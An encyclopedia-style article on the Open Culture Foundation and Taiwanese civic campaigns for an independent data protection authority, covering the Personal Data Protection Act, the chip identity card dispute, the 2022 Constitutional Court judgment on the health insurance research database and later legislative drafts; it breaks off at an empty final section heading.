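# The Open Culture Foundation and the campaign for an independent data protection authority in Taiwan

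## OCF, Taiwan's data protection law and the digital identity card dispute, to 2021

The Open Culture Foundation (OCF) is a Taiwanese non-profit organisation that promotes open technology and digital rights. With other civic groups, it has pressed Taiwan's government to create an independent data protection authority, a public body outside the ministries that would supervise how the state and private companies use personal data. Taiwan has had a data protection law since 1995, now called the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), but it left enforcement to each industry's own regulator. The demand for a single authority grew during a dispute over a compulsory identity card with a chip, which the cabinet approved in December 2018 and suspended in January 2021.

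### The foundation and its allies

Members of Taiwan's open-source communities, who publish software code for anyone to read, reuse and change, set up OCF in 2014. Its basic work was to act as the legal entity for informal groups of programmers, which have no legal personality of their own, and to handle their paperwork and money. By 2024 it was doing this for more than forty communities, according to OCF's *強化隱私* (2024), a study of privacy campaigns in Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong.

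OCF later moved from open source, open government and open data into digital rights advocacy because, as it explains in *數位人權在臺灣* (2023), written with the Taiwan Association for Human Rights (TAHR), it saw how deeply technology affects society. According to a profile by Prokscha, it now also trains activists to protect themselves online and monitors the state's requests to technology companies for user data. Because OCF wants ministries to publish more of their data, it has its own reason to care about the boundary between public information and personal records.

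OCF's usual partners on privacy are TAHR, a rights group with long experience of litigation, and the Judicial Reform Foundation (JRF), a legal reform group. The three work closely together but do not always ask for the same thing. TAHR was the first of them to raise the question of an authority.

### What the PDPA covered

The 1995 Computer-Processed Personal Data Protection Act did not cover paper files, and in the private sector it applied only to certain trades, among them hospitals, schools, banks, insurers and telephone companies. The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, rewrote the law in 2010, and most of the new text took effect in October 2012. The rewrite removed both limits, as shown in the Ministry of Justice's *電腦處理個人資料保護法修正條文對照表* (2010), which sets the old articles beside the new ones and gives the reasons for each change. The law now covered any person, company or association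 that kept data on other people, except for purely private or household use.

The definition of personal data lists examples, including names, birth dates, identity numbers, fingerprints, finances and social activities. It also covers any other information that can identify a person directly or indirectly. OCF and TAHR note that Taiwanese courts have disagreed over whether a mobile phone number falls into this last category.

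Article 6 of the 2010 text gave stricter protection to five kinds of sensitive data: medical care, genetics, sex life, health examinations and criminal records. Collecting or using these required an exception, such as an express legal provision or necessary research into medicine, public health or crime prevention. In 2015 the legislature loosened the exceptions. TAHR's *國發會個資法修法公聽會發言單* (2019), a speaking note for a government hearing, objects that researchers could now examine complete, identifiable records as long as the results they disclosed identified nobody. In TAHR's view, this left sensitive data under looser conditions than ordinary data.

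For ordinary data in government hands the main rule is Article 16. A public body must use data within its legal duties and for the purpose for which it collected them. Use for any other purpose is secondary use, and the article permits it on seven grounds:

- an express provision of law;
- national security or the public interest;
- averting danger to the person's life, body, freedom or property;
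- preventing serious harm to the rights of others;
- statistics or academic research that is necessary in the public interest, if the data or the published results cannot identify anyone;
- the person's own benefit;
- the person's written consent.

Consent is thus one of seven grounds for secondary use. A tax office could give a university income records for a study of inequality without asking the taxpayers, if it first removed whatever identified them. The article does not define "public interest", and Liu, Li and Tu (2021), in *Privacy Perils of Open Data and Data Sharing*, count the term's ambiguity among the law's main weaknesses. They also point to the lack of an opt-out, which would let a person stop a use that otherwise goes ahead without consent. The PDPA let people demand that a body stop using data it had collected unlawfully or no longer needed, but it gave them no such right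 against a lawful secondary use. TAHR was by then contesting this point in a lawsuit about health insurance records.

### Supervision without a single authority

The drafters of 2010 accepted, in their note on Article 22, that a law this broad ought to have a dedicated authority. But they argued that every business that keeps customer files, from banks to video rental shops, already had a regulator, which might as well oversee the files too. The law therefore gave the power to inspect and fine to the ministry in charge of each industry and to city and county governments.

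In some ways the rewrite made supervision more fragmented. Under the 1995 law, the Ministry of Justice coordinated enforcement and acted as regulator for industries that had none. The rewrite removed that role. It also removed a complaints procedure under which people could appeal a public body's refusal of their request to the agency supervising that body, which had two months to report back. After 2010 they had to use the ordinary administrative appeal or go to court. In 2019 the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, took over the writing of the PDPA's detailed rules from the Ministry of Justice, but this gave it no general power of inspection.

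A leak at the car-sharing service iRent shows how this worked for a company. In early 2023, when the 2010 penalties still applied, about 400,000 user records leaked. Because iRent rents out vehicles, the highway authority handled the case. The law allowed such a regulator to enter the premises, demand explanations and copy files. For poor security, however, it first had to order improvements, and it could fine the company only if those fell short. The authority fined iRent NT$200,000, the most the law allowed for a single penalty of this kind, or about half a New Taiwan dollar per record. OCF and TAHR cite the case as proof that the penalties were too light. They add that ministries treated data protection as a side task, had no specialist staff and seldom checked a company unprompted.

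If the same records had instead leaked from the Ministry of the Interior, which keeps the household registers, the ministry would have had to inform the people affected. Inspections under Article 22 and the law's fines applied only to non-public bodies, so the ministry would have faced neither. According to the Ministry of Justice's notes, if an agency failed to inform those affected, its superior was to investigate, order it to comply and discipline any official at fault. The Ministry of the Interior's superior is the Executive Yuan, the cabinet in which the interior minister sits.

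The courts were outside that chain of command. Prosecutors could charge an official who had committed a crime, and victims who could not prove their actual loss could sue for between NT$500 and NT$20,000 each. Total compensation for one incident was normally capped at NT$200 million, which 400,000 people would reach at the minimum award. The Control Yuan, a separate branch of government that investigates official misconduct, could also open an inquiry, but the PDPA gave it no special role.

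At the National Development Council's hearing on amending the PDPA on 15 August 2019, TAHR's first proposal was an independent authority, because the existing regulators applied the law unevenly and often lacked the capacity to enforce it. TAHR also wanted compulsory assessments before risky processing, stricter rules on consent and an opt-out from secondary use. It cited the planned identity card as one example of a project that had gone ahead without a publicly available assessment.

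A new office inside an existing ministry would not have met this complaint. An authority's independence depends on who appoints its members, whether a government can remove them before their terms end, and who controls their budget. It also depends on the authority's powers over ministries. A body that can inspect a shop but only write letters to the Ministry of the Interior does not constrain the larger holder of data. When the government later drafted its reform, the Judicial Reform Foundation argued that nominal independence was not enough and that the regulator needed real means of enforcement against government agencies.

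### The plan for a chip card

Taiwanese citizens must carry a national identity card. The existing card is paper, and anyone who also wants to prove their identity online can apply for a separate Citizen Digital Certificate. The Ministry of the Interior planned to combine the two in a plastic card with a chip, the New eID, and to replace every paper card with it. Holders could leave the certificate inactive, but they could not get a card without the chip.

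The government had tried something similar in 1998 and again in 2005. In 2005 Taiwan's constitutional court struck down, in Interpretation No. 603, a rule that denied an identity card to anyone who refused to give fingerprints. Lo recalls on the fact-checking site Cofacts that Lai Ching-te had proposed the petition to the court, and that Tsai Ing-wen and Hsu Kuo-yung were among its signatories. Fifteen years later Tsai was president and Hsu was the interior minister responsible for the chip card. In the slides *數位身分證的憲法爭議*, Lin (2020), a lawyer on JRF's executive committee, treated the ruling as a test that a fingerprint card had failed, a paper card had passed and the new chip card had yet to face.

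The government defended the new card in a November 2020 briefing, *數位身分識別證說明簡報* (2020), which described chip cards as the world trend and said that 82 per cent of the countries that issue identity cards used them in 2017. It also said that the new card would be harder to forge and would show less than the paper card, which displayed eleven items of personal data to anyone who saw it. The ministry added that nobody could read the protected data on the chip unless the holder entered a code. TAHR and Taiwan Democracy Watch's *有關全面換發晶片身分證（eID）之建議* (2019) had already answered the forgery argument by citing the ministry's own tender documents, which said the paper card had 21 security features.

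The order in which the ministry acted hurt its credibility. It commissioned a planning study in April 2019 and gave the card-making contract to the state printing works that June, months before the study was due. The rules for replacing the cards appeared only in March 2020, backdated to January 2019. In the slides *戶籍、身分個資與國家安全*, Liao (2020), a computer scientist at National Chung Hsing University, called this shooting the arrow and then painting the target. By then the printing works had awarded a contract of about NT$3.3 billion for cards and equipment. The Control Yuan began its own inquiry into the procurement in November 2019, according to its *調查報告*.

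### The objections on security and law

OCF Lab, the foundation's publication, criticised the card on 5 March 2020. According to Lo's summary, the commentary complained that thieves might skim data from the card's radio chip, that outsiders could not inspect the technology, and that the government was imposing it without public agreement. OCF then commissioned articles comparing digital identity in Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea, since officials had mostly looked to Europe and the United States. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that paid for part of this work, reports that OCF also found a gap in the law, because the Household Registration Act, the legal basis of the identity card, dealt only with paper.

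Lawyers at the Information Law Center of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, developed the same objection. The ministry relied on its power to set the card's "format". The centre's *數位身分證與身分識別問答集* (2021) argues that the legislature granted that power half a century earlier with paper in mind, and that a chip makes it far easier to track and profile the holder. A draft regulation did prohibit forcing anyone to have their card read, but it named no supervisor and set no penalty, so the centre expected it to be ineffective. In November 2020 the centre had published a report that recommended delaying the card and warned of "immediate and serious threats" to Taiwan's democratic system, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

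The critics hoped a special law would settle design choices such as how services check for stolen cards. If each login sends a query to a government server, the government gets a record of where every citizen logs in. German law requires each service to download its own list of blocked cards and check against it locally. In the slides *數位足跡的人權侵害* (Ho, 2020), TAHR's deputy secretary-general Ho Ming-hsuan offered this as a way to prevent much of the tracking. Taiwan's plan left such choices to the ministry.

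Ho also wrote the best-known article on the card in OCF Lab's series, *Digital ID in Taiwan* (Ho, 2020). Ho objected that the government had tested the chip but not the systems around it, that the card would leave trails of its holder's activity, that a software supplier had also built systems for financial institutions in China, and that the cabinet refused to legislate. The article reports a call from civil society and academia for new laws, an independent data protection body, and a halt to the card until both existed. OCF's 2024 study cites the article as OCF's own warning, but it is better evidence of TAHR's position, which OCF was willing to publish.

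OCF was probably calling for an authority by July 2020, eleven months after TAHR did. On 9 July it announced on Twitter "4 key points" for the government's attention. These are probably the four requests from the campaign that APC lists: let people keep a non-digital card, do not force them to carry the chip card, open the system's source code, and "establish an agency for data protection and supervision of the eID". By the end of July the digital minister, Audrey Tang, had also spoken in favour of a data protection body, according to *New data protection agency may be coming to Taiwan* (Burt, 2020).

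### Two petitions and a lawsuit

The two groups ran separate petitions. TAHR's eventually drew 2,718 signatures and was under way by early June 2020, when Chan (2020), in *數位身分證比你想像的還要危險*, a student newspaper report, put the total above 1,500. OCF's drew 1,392. OCF's 2024 study sets out what each demanded:

| | TAHR's petition | OCF's petition |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Halt the replacement until the law changes | Amend the law or pass a new one |
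| The card | Keep an option without a chip | No demand |
| Independent authority | Create it first | No demand |
| Disclosure | No demand | Publish the plans for the card |

OCF wanted an authority but did not ask its signatories to demand one. The study's interviews suggest that this reflected a difference in temperament between groups. An unnamed representative of a technology-minded group described concentrating on technical risks and better security, and still meeting resistance from programmers who wanted new digital services. A human rights group took a harder line and wanted the card stopped until full legislation and a system of accountability were in place.

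TAHR and JRF also went to court in 2020, with 58 plaintiffs and a team of volunteer lawyers. They brought a preventive action, which asks a court to forbid an official act before it happens. Once the ministry declared the paper cards invalid, anyone who refused a chip would have no valid identity card and could not vote, so a remedy after the event would come too late. OCF was not one of the organisers. It served as technical consultant, explaining the risks with examples from abroad. (Its 2024 study gives November 2020 as the date of filing in one place and implies the middle of that year in another.)

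### Suspension and dismissal

The ministry first planned to issue the cards in October 2020, but the pandemic delayed the equipment. The new schedule set trials for January 2021 in Penghu County, Hsinchu City and two districts of New Taipei, and a nationwide rollout for July. In November 2020 a Legislative Yuan committee froze NT$400 million of the budget, and members of the governing party were among those urging delay. The trial areas then pulled out. According to *唐鳳直播也挺不住!eID 爭議一次看!*, by the news site Watchout, Hsinchu City was the last to do so, asking for a pause on 25 December, four days after Hsu and Tang had defended the card in a live broadcast. On 21 January 2021 Premier Su Tseng-chang told the cabinet that the project would resume only after a special law was in place.

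APC credits OCF with an important role in this outcome, but its account adapts material OCF supplied about a project APC had helped to fund, and many others were campaigning for the same result. An activist interviewed for OCF's study thought the contractors' business in China had alarmed the public far more than surveillance or losing control over personal data. If so, the campaign stopped the card without convincing many people about privacy, and a government could revive the project with safer suppliers. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Amnesty International Taiwan was still asking for a dedicated body to oversee the card in August 2021.

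The Taipei High Administrative Court dismissed the lawsuit in May 2023. Because the card had been suspended, the court found no imminent harm, which a preventive action requires. It acknowledged the risks to privacy and to people's control over their data, and said that the government should build better safeguards. TAHR and JRF declared that the case had served its purpose because the rollout they had sued to stop had been halted. They did not obtain a binding decision on whether the state may require every citizen to carry an identity card with a chip.

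## The health insurance database case and the 2022 judgment

TAHR's lawsuit over health insurance records began before the identity card dispute, in 2012, when seven people told the government to stop giving their records to researchers. It ended on 12 August 2022 with Constitutional Court Judgment No. 13 of 2022 (the 2022 judgment). The court let the research continue but held that the law did not protect people well enough, and it gave the authorities three years to fix it. One of the gaps it named was the lack of independent supervision, so the government now had a deadline for addressing a demand that civic groups had been making since 2019.

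### How claims records became research data

Taiwan introduced compulsory National Health Insurance in 1995, with the state as the only insurer. To get paid, hospitals and clinics send patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment records to the National Health Insurance Administration (NHIA), which runs the scheme. By 2014 more than 99.9 per cent of the population were enrolled in the scheme, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Anyone who wanted to keep their records from the state would have had to pay for all their own medical care.

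In 1998 the government commissioned the National Health Research Institutes to build a research database from the claims, and outside researchers gained access in 2000. In 2016 the NHIA took the data back and began supplying researchers through its own centre. From 2011 a data centre at the health ministry also offered claims records, alongside registers of births, deaths and disabilities. According to the Constitutional Court's *111年憲判字第13號判決* (2022), applicants needed a certificate from a research ethics committee and approval from the agency holding the data, under rules the agencies had written themselves.

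In defense of the database, government agencies told the court that researchers had used it to produce 7,177 papers between 2006 and 2021, a figure that Justice Huang Jau-yuan repeats in a dissent, *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* (Huang, 2022). Researchers who use existing records also avoid the cost of recruiting patients, and the records help officials plan for epidemics. Public health researchers added that a database of the whole population could reveal inequalities missed by clinical studies, which often focus on better-off patients.

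TAHR objected that patients had neither agreed to the research nor had any way to leave it, though it did not dispute that research could be useful. In *Constitutional Court Rules on National Health Insurance Case* (2022), a statement on the day of the judgment, TAHR also objected that the data went to industrial as well as academic projects.

### Ten years of litigation

The seven applicants sent their letters in May and June 2012. TAHR, Taiwan Women's Link and the Civic Coalition for Monitoring National Health Insurance coordinated the effort, and TAHR's secretary-general at the time, Tsai Chi-hsun, was one of the applicants. The applicants accepted that the NHIA needed their records to run the insurance, and objected only to the secondary use of those records for outside research.

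The NHIA refused within weeks. It said that the research improved public health, that it had followed the data protection law then in force, and that it controlled access strictly. The applicants lost an administrative appeal and then sued. The Taipei High Administrative Court dismissed the suit, the Supreme Administrative Court sent it back in 2014 for another hearing, and the lower court dismissed it again. In 2017 the Supreme Administrative Court rejected the final appeal.

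That defeat allowed the applicants to file a constitutional challenge to the law itself, which they did in December 2017. They argued that the PDPA applied the same conditions to a small study as to a compulsory database of the whole population. They also argued that it let any academic research in medicine or health, however trivial, override a patient's wishes, and that it left the agency to judge its own compliance.

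At the hearing in April 2022, the health ministry answered that people who left the database would bias the samples. The National Development Council, which was responsible for interpreting the PDPA, said the law already gave people enough control because they could ask an agency to delete their data or stop processing or using it. It also argued that health records differed from the fingerprints in the 2005 identity card case because researchers did not use the records to identify anyone. In a brief to the court, the applicants replied that the state had to justify restricting a right, and that they did not first have to prove harm. They added that ethics committees did not assess whether a project was important enough to the public. The court then took two extra months to decide, citing the case's possible effects on the whole country, the Taipei Times reported.

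### What remains after the names are gone

Much of the dispute turned on de-identification, the alteration of personal data so that nobody should be able to recognise the people in them. According to Huang, the NHIA deleted two items, the name and the address, and replaced others, such as identity numbers and treatment dates, with codes. An invented example shows why this may not be enough:

| Code | Birth year | Township | Diagnosis | Also treated for |
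|---|---|---|---|---|
| K41 | 1956 | A | Diabetes | Cataract |
| P08 | 1956 | A | Diabetes | Back pain |
| R93 | 1956 | A | Wilson's disease | Depression |
| T27 | 1956 | B | Wilson's disease | Asthma |

Suppose a local newspaper has interviewed a retired teacher in Township A, born in 1956, about living with Wilson's disease, a rare disorder in which copper builds up in the body. Only record R93 in the file fits that description, so anyone who has read the interview and can see the file also learns about the teacher's depression. The match is nearly certain if the file covers the whole population, but less certain if it covers only a sample, which may leave out someone else who fits. The NHIA offered researchers both kinds of file, one covering everybody and one covering two million people.

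Deleting the township would leave two candidates, R93 and T27. But a researcher studying whether the disease clusters in certain places needs the township. Under one standard method in American health privacy rules, data holders must remove 18 kinds of detail, including any place smaller than a state, before the data count as de-identified. Researchers who need a town or a birth date can have it if they sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone. Huang argued that Taiwan's constitution required something closer to these rules than deleting two items.

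The agencies had also relied on encryption. In another dissent, *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* (Hsieh, 2022), Justice Hsieh Ming-yang explains that coding replaces an identifier but leaves a possible route back to the person, whereas anonymisation cuts that route or makes it prohibitively expensive. Encryption only restricts access to a file, and anyone with the key can read everything in it. Ministry staff had encrypted claims data at the NHIA, taken them away and kept the key, so even the 2017 ruling against the applicants found that the data were not de-identified. The judges still upheld the secondary use, borrowing the research exception that Article 16 of the PDPA makes for ordinary data.

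The Constitutional Court defined personal data broadly. A record remains personal data if any method, however difficult, could trace it back to a person. Only a record that nobody could trace falls outside the constitutional right to information privacy. The court held that an individual's insurance records always remain personal data, whether coded or not, because medical histories vary so much. On this view, all four rows of the table are personal data, including the two unremarkable cases of diabetes.

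The court was more permissive about what researchers may do with such data. Article 6 of the PDPA allows medical research with data that cannot identify a specific person. The court read this as requiring the removal of direct identifiers, so that an ordinary person using current technology at reasonable cost, with no additional information, could not recognise anyone. Record R93 would probably pass this test, since the reader also needed the newspaper to identify the person. The court rejected full anonymisation as an alternative because researchers could no longer compare variables and find connections between them.

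Coded records can therefore be lawful to use in research and still be personal data. This mattered to the applicants because people keep a constitutional right to control their records only while the records count as personal.

### What the court decided

The Constitutional Court's own summary (2022) gives the votes of the fifteen justices on each point:

| Issue | Ruling | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 exception for medical research | Constitutional | 14–1 on clarity, 10–5 on proportionality |
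| No independent supervision of data protection | Risk of unconstitutionality; legislate within three years | 9–6 |
| No clear statutory rules for the database | Unconstitutional; legislate within three years | 15–0 |
| No right to stop secondary use | Unconstitutional; legislate within three years, or people may demand a stop | 12–3 |

The court applied a stricter test to the research exception than it had used for fingerprints in 2005. Health records can reveal domestic violence, pregnancies and a person's movements, and a leak could affect someone's job or insurance. The state therefore needed an especially important public interest and the least intrusive means of serving it. The majority thought the exception passed because it covered only public bodies and academic institutions, only necessary statistics or research in medicine and health, and only de-identified data.

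Five justices disagreed. Huang, whose dissent the other four joined, pointed out that medical research includes student theses and projects that companies commission. Justice Yang Hui-chin, in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* (Yang, 2022), doubted that a study of freckle removal could justify compulsory use of anyone's records. The majority had said that an independent mechanism should examine each application strictly, and Huang took this to show that the exception itself was too broad.

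The unanimous ruling concerned the database's legal basis. The National Health Insurance Act set out how the NHIA could collect records, but for their storage and use it only referred to the PDPA, a general law with no specific rules for releasing health data. The court held that a statute, rather than the agencies' internal rules, must specify who may store, transmit and release the records, for what purposes, under what conditions and with what safeguards.

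On the opt-out, the court found that the PDPA's existing rights to stop the use of personal data did not cover lawful research with accurate records. It held that people do not lose all later control over their data merely because the law lets the state use it without prior consent. The legislature could still define exceptions in which nobody may opt out. The judgment did not let people opt out immediately, and TAHR urged the NHIA to stop the secondary use without waiting for new legislation.

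Huang considered the automatic right to opt out after three years the most forceful part of the judgment. Justice Tsai Tzung-jen, writing for three dissenters on this point in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分協同、部分不同意見書* (Tsai, 2022), suspected the court of legislating in parliament's place. On 12 August 2025, the day the three-year deadline expired, the NHIA announced that people could apply to opt out, as the Taipei Times reported, although the legislature did not pass a health data law until that December.

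How much an opt-out harms research depends on who uses it. Huang cited British figures showing that about 5.4 per cent of patients had opted out by April 2022, and noted that the NHIA was already giving researchers a sample of under a tenth of the population. But patients who opt out are self-selected, so the remaining data may not be representative in the way a random sample is. Robbins and Tang (2022), in *How Asia's Digital Governance Beacon Balances Data Privacy and the 'Public Good'*, point to people with HIV, who have faced intense medical surveillance in Taiwan and may be especially likely to opt out. If half of them did, the national opt-out rate would barely change, but studies of HIV would suffer badly. The ministry's worry about bias was therefore reasonable for some diseases, but the ministry had not shown that this worry justified refusing everyone an opt-out.

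### The warning about supervision

The court found that the PDPA and related laws, taken as a whole, lacked an independent mechanism to supervise data protection, and that this created a *risk* of unconstitutionality. Many accounts overstate this finding; the court did not declare the gap unconstitutional. It called independent supervision a key safeguard and ordered the authorities to legislate within three years. Unlike its order on the opt-out, this order set no automatic consequence for missing the deadline.

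The court also left the design to the legislature. It could create a single authority for all personal data, as TAHR had requested in 2019, or separate independent mechanisms under the laws for each field. A note to the judgment gives European data protection authorities as examples.

The court ruled that the absence of rules on supervisory safeguards was unconstitutional for health insurance records, but for personal data in general it warned only of a risk of unconstitutionality. As late as December 2025, the Taipei Times reported that the court had ruled the lack of oversight unconstitutional, without mentioning this risk. *Constitutional Court Found National Health Insurance Database Lacking Proper Privacy Protection*, a summary by Juang and Niu for the law firm Lee and Li, also omits the word "risk". The confusion is understandable, because the unanimous ruling on the database lists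 supervisory safeguards among the matters that a statute must settle.

Five of the six dissenters wanted a stronger ruling, so the court was less divided about the need for supervision than the 9–6 vote suggests. Huang objected to a second warning, seventeen years after the court had asked for organisational and procedural safeguards in the 2005 fingerprint case. Huang wrote that an outside authority could set standards for de-identification, investigate serious cases, impose penalties and monitor how agencies link their databases. Ethics committees could not do this work because they sit inside research institutions and examine proposed studies rather than the management of the database.

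Hsu Tzong-li, the court's presiding justice, went further in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* (Hsu, 2022). A legislature normally has some choice of safeguards, but Hsu argued that this choice narrows as the intrusion grows. In this case, the state compelled people to supply intimate records, passed the records on without consent and left people unable to find out what happened to them afterward. In Hsu's view, only independent third-party supervision could satisfy due process.

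Justice Wu Chen-huan objected for the opposite reason, arguing in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* (Wu, 2022) that the applicants had never asked the court to rule on supervision and that the choice belonged to the legislature. Independent agencies weaken the cabinet's control over the executive and its responsibility to parliament, so earlier case law treated them as exceptions that needed special justification. Wu added that European law could not create a constitutional duty in Taiwan.

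Tsai voted with the majority and stressed that the court had issued only a warning, which left the legislature wide discretion. But Tsai also made one of the clearest arguments for an independent authority. Someone who suspects a ministry of misusing their data must discover the misuse, find evidence and pay for a lawsuit, while the ministry both uses the data and supervises that use. Tsai argued that supervision has to begin before the harm occurs, because the data may have spread beyond recovery by the time a court intervenes.

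Huang qualified the same demand, warning that if courts and legislators concentrate on creating a supervisor, they may avoid deciding which uses of data the state should forbid. An independent authority that applies a very permissive law will approve many uses. TAHR had a similar worry, predicting that public bodies and powerful companies would treat the judgment's ruling on Article 6 as permission to proceed. The court had also declined to review Article 16, so the broad grounds for secondary use of ordinary government data did not change.

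### OCF's part in the case

OCF did not bring this case. It did not exist when the applicants sent their letters in 2012. It is not among the parties or representatives named in the judgment, or among the groups that TAHR credits with organising the letters. It may have supported the applicants in public, but there is no evidence that it funded the litigation or supplied legal or technical help, as it did in the identity card lawsuit.

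Chia-Shuo Tang, who later became OCF's research manager, co-wrote the October 2022 article in The Diplomat that raised the problem of HIV research. The byline gives no affiliation and the article does not mention OCF, so it is evidence of Tang's views rather than the foundation's. Robbins and Tang called the judgment a moderate victory and compared it with the suspension of the identity card, because critics in both disputes had succeeded by attacking the lack of clear legal rules. They also warned that combining databases could still expose people. They wrote that the court saw no problem as long as nobody could identify the data directly, but this omits the court's finding that coded health records remain personal data.

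## Building the commission, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, nine months after the 2022 judgment, the Legislative Yuan wrote an independent authority into the PDPA. In October 2025, two months after the court's deadline, it enacted provisions setting out most of the detailed powers of that authority, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). The commission still did not exist in mid-November 2026 because the legislature had not passed its organic act, the separate statute that gives a Taiwanese agency its legal existence, structure and members.

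### What the 2023 amendment changed

A new Article 1-1 named the PDPC as the authority in charge of the whole PDPA. The PDPC was to take over all the supervisory powers of ministries and local governments on the day it was established, as the Legislative Yuan's comparison of the 2023 and 2025 texts shows.

The amendment also raised the fines for companies that protect data poorly, which had been capped at NT$200,000 at the time of the iRent leak. A regulator could now fine a company NT$20,000 to NT$2 million without first ordering it to improve. It could impose a fine of NT$150,000 to NT$15 million if the company then failed to fix the problem, or immediately if the violation was serious. For a leak the size of iRent's, the maximum fine rose from NT$0.50 to NT$37.50 per record.

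While the bill was in the legislature, Focus Taiwan, an English-language news service, reported that the new agency would impose the higher fines. Instead, existing regulators were given the power to impose them. The fines took effect in 2023, but the cabinet had to set the date for Article 1-1 to take effect, and the national law database still listed none in June 2026. Even with a date, the PDPA's supervisor would have had no commissioners to make decisions and no inspectors to send out without an organic act.

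In December 2023 the cabinet opened a Preparatory Office to plan the commission and draft the laws it needed. The office could write rules and advise ministries, but existing regulators kept the power to inspect and fine companies, and nobody gained a new power to inspect the ministries.

### OCF's study of privacy campaigns

OCF published its study of privacy campaigns in Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong a few months later, with money from the Open Society Foundations. The evidence came from 19 advocates: 15 registered organisations, two informal networks and two individuals. They returned 18 questionnaires, each with 15 open questions, and the researchers held 12 online interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Only five of the registered organisations were Taiwanese. A sample this small can show how campaigners think, but the study's findings about public attitudes are the campaigners' impressions.

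All the interviewees who discussed Taiwan blamed inadequate law for the risks to privacy. One academic said the PDPA did not make clear whether metadata, such as records of when and where someone uses an online service, count as personal data. The same academic wanted special laws for sensitive cases, such as the pandemic, when the government linked public and private databases without clear legal authority or supervision. Another thought that officials preferred a loose law because they wanted to collect data easily, and that the lack of a dedicated authority made the problem worse. A later Control Yuan inquiry raised a related problem with cookies and tracking pixels, which let companies follow people's behaviour online even though their main purpose is not to identify people.

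Campaigners also found it hard to interest the public. One of them said many Taiwanese believe that people who have done nothing wrong need not worry about surveillance, and traced this attitude to decades of martial law. Most advocates had trained in law or the social sciences and needed programmers to explain how a system worked. The study recommends that technical groups supply this expertise and lawyers bring the case. According to the study, lawsuits are useful mainly for delaying a policy, but they take up staff time and depend on the views of individual judges.

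The study is less reliable on the law. It says the Constitutional Court upheld Article 16 of the PDPA, but the court had declined to review that article.

Its South Korean chapter is the most relevant to the design of an authority. South Korea had a Personal Information Protection Commission, but until 2020 it could only give policy advice. In January 2020 the National Assembly amended three data laws together. The amendments allowed the use of pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers, without consent for statistics, research and public record-keeping. They also allowed other reuse without consent if the new purpose was closely related to the original one.

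The original bills did little to strengthen the commission. Civic groups lobbied for more, and the final version let the commission investigate independently, handle disputes over data misuse and assess other agencies' plans for using data. The commission stayed within the prime minister's office, though the prime minister nominally could not direct this work.

Korean campaigners won a stronger regulator but lost most of the argument about what it should regulate. Jinbonet, a digital rights group, feared that technology companies would pass off market research as "scientific research". The government refused to change its definition of pseudonymised data. Another group, Open Net, asked the Constitutional Court to let people see the pseudonymised records held about them. The court refused, reasoning that such records cannot identify anyone on their own and that other safeguards existed. Open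 Net objected that people may claim compensation from a company that pseudonymises data badly, but cannot get the evidence without seeing the records.

Justice Huang had warned in 2022 that Taiwan might likewise create a supervisory authority without deciding which uses of data to forbid. The government handled the two questions separately, and its next amendment to the PDPA dealt with supervision but did not change the grounds for secondary use in Articles 6 and 16.

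### The December 2024 draft

The Executive Yuan released its draft of that amendment on 20 December 2024, less than eight months before the court's deadline. In a detailed opinion issued in its own name, the Judicial Reform Foundation (JRF) argued that the draft was too weak to satisfy the 2022 judgment.

JRF's main complaint concerned government agencies. The draft added a four-article chapter on supervising them. In JRF's view, three articles restated what any agency should already be doing, such as auditing itself, answering questions and correcting faults. The other let the PDPC publicly name an agency that broke the law, but only for "serious violations", and left the agency to discipline its own officials.

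It also objected to a new threshold for breach notices. The PDPA already required an organisation to tell people when their data leaked. Under the draft, it would have to tell them, and report to the regulator, only if the leak posed a "significant risk of harm". A clinic that lost a file of psychiatric appointments, for example, would decide for itself whether the risk was significant. If it decided the risk was not, it would not have to tell the patients or the regulator. JRF pointed out that organisations have an incentive to play down their own leaks.

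The government argued that reporting every minor incident would draw resources away from urgent ones, and cited Japanese and South Korean law as models. JRF replied that neither country made notification depend on the degree of harm. It also separated two duties that the draft had combined. Telling people about a leak lets them protect themselves and costs relatively little. Reporting to a regulator starts an investigation, so there is a better case for limiting it. JRF suggested that the government list the types of incident that organisations must report to the regulator, but set no threshold for telling people.

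JRF also complained that the comment period was 21 days, including 14 working days, instead of the 60 days it called mandatory. The period ran from 20 December 2024 to 10 January 2025.

### The joint statement of February 2025

OCF's demands at this stage appear in *數位人權刻不容緩* (2025), a joint statement to President Lai Ching-te with nine points on digital rights. The occasion was RightsCon, an international digital rights conference that Taiwan's government supported as a partner. The Chinese text lists JRF, TAHR, Amnesty International Taiwan and OCF as initiators. Three other groups endorsed the statement, though the English version lists all seven as initiators.

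In the statement, the groups asked the government to keep its promise to establish the PDPC before August 2025. They wanted the commission to have the functions and resources of a second-tier agency, which in Taiwan is a ministry-level body directly below the cabinet. The resources had to be enough for it to supervise both government and companies. The groups also asked for further amendments to the PDPA, drafted with civil society's participation.

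A commission of equal rank could more easily demand files from senior officials at the Ministry of the Interior, but it would still need a budget to hire technical staff who understand the systems those officials run.

The statement's demands on leaks focused on the household registers, which record where and with whom people live. According to the groups, more than 23 million records leaked in 2022, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. They asked the government to stop further damage, carry out a plan of remedies, complete an independent investigation and explain the leak to the public. They also wanted standard procedures, with deadlines, for future leaks from public bodies. JRF's opinion also cites the leak as proof that agencies escape responsibility. Neither document explains how the records got out.

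The joint statement refers readers to a separate civil-society statement on the draft and does not repeat JRF's criticism of the harm threshold or the short consultation. OCF's position on those details is therefore less clear than its support for a well-resourced commission and an inquiry into the leak. The joint statement's other points, on health data and artificial intelligence, concern what the state may do with data rather than who should supervise it.

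### How the 2025 law compares with the demands

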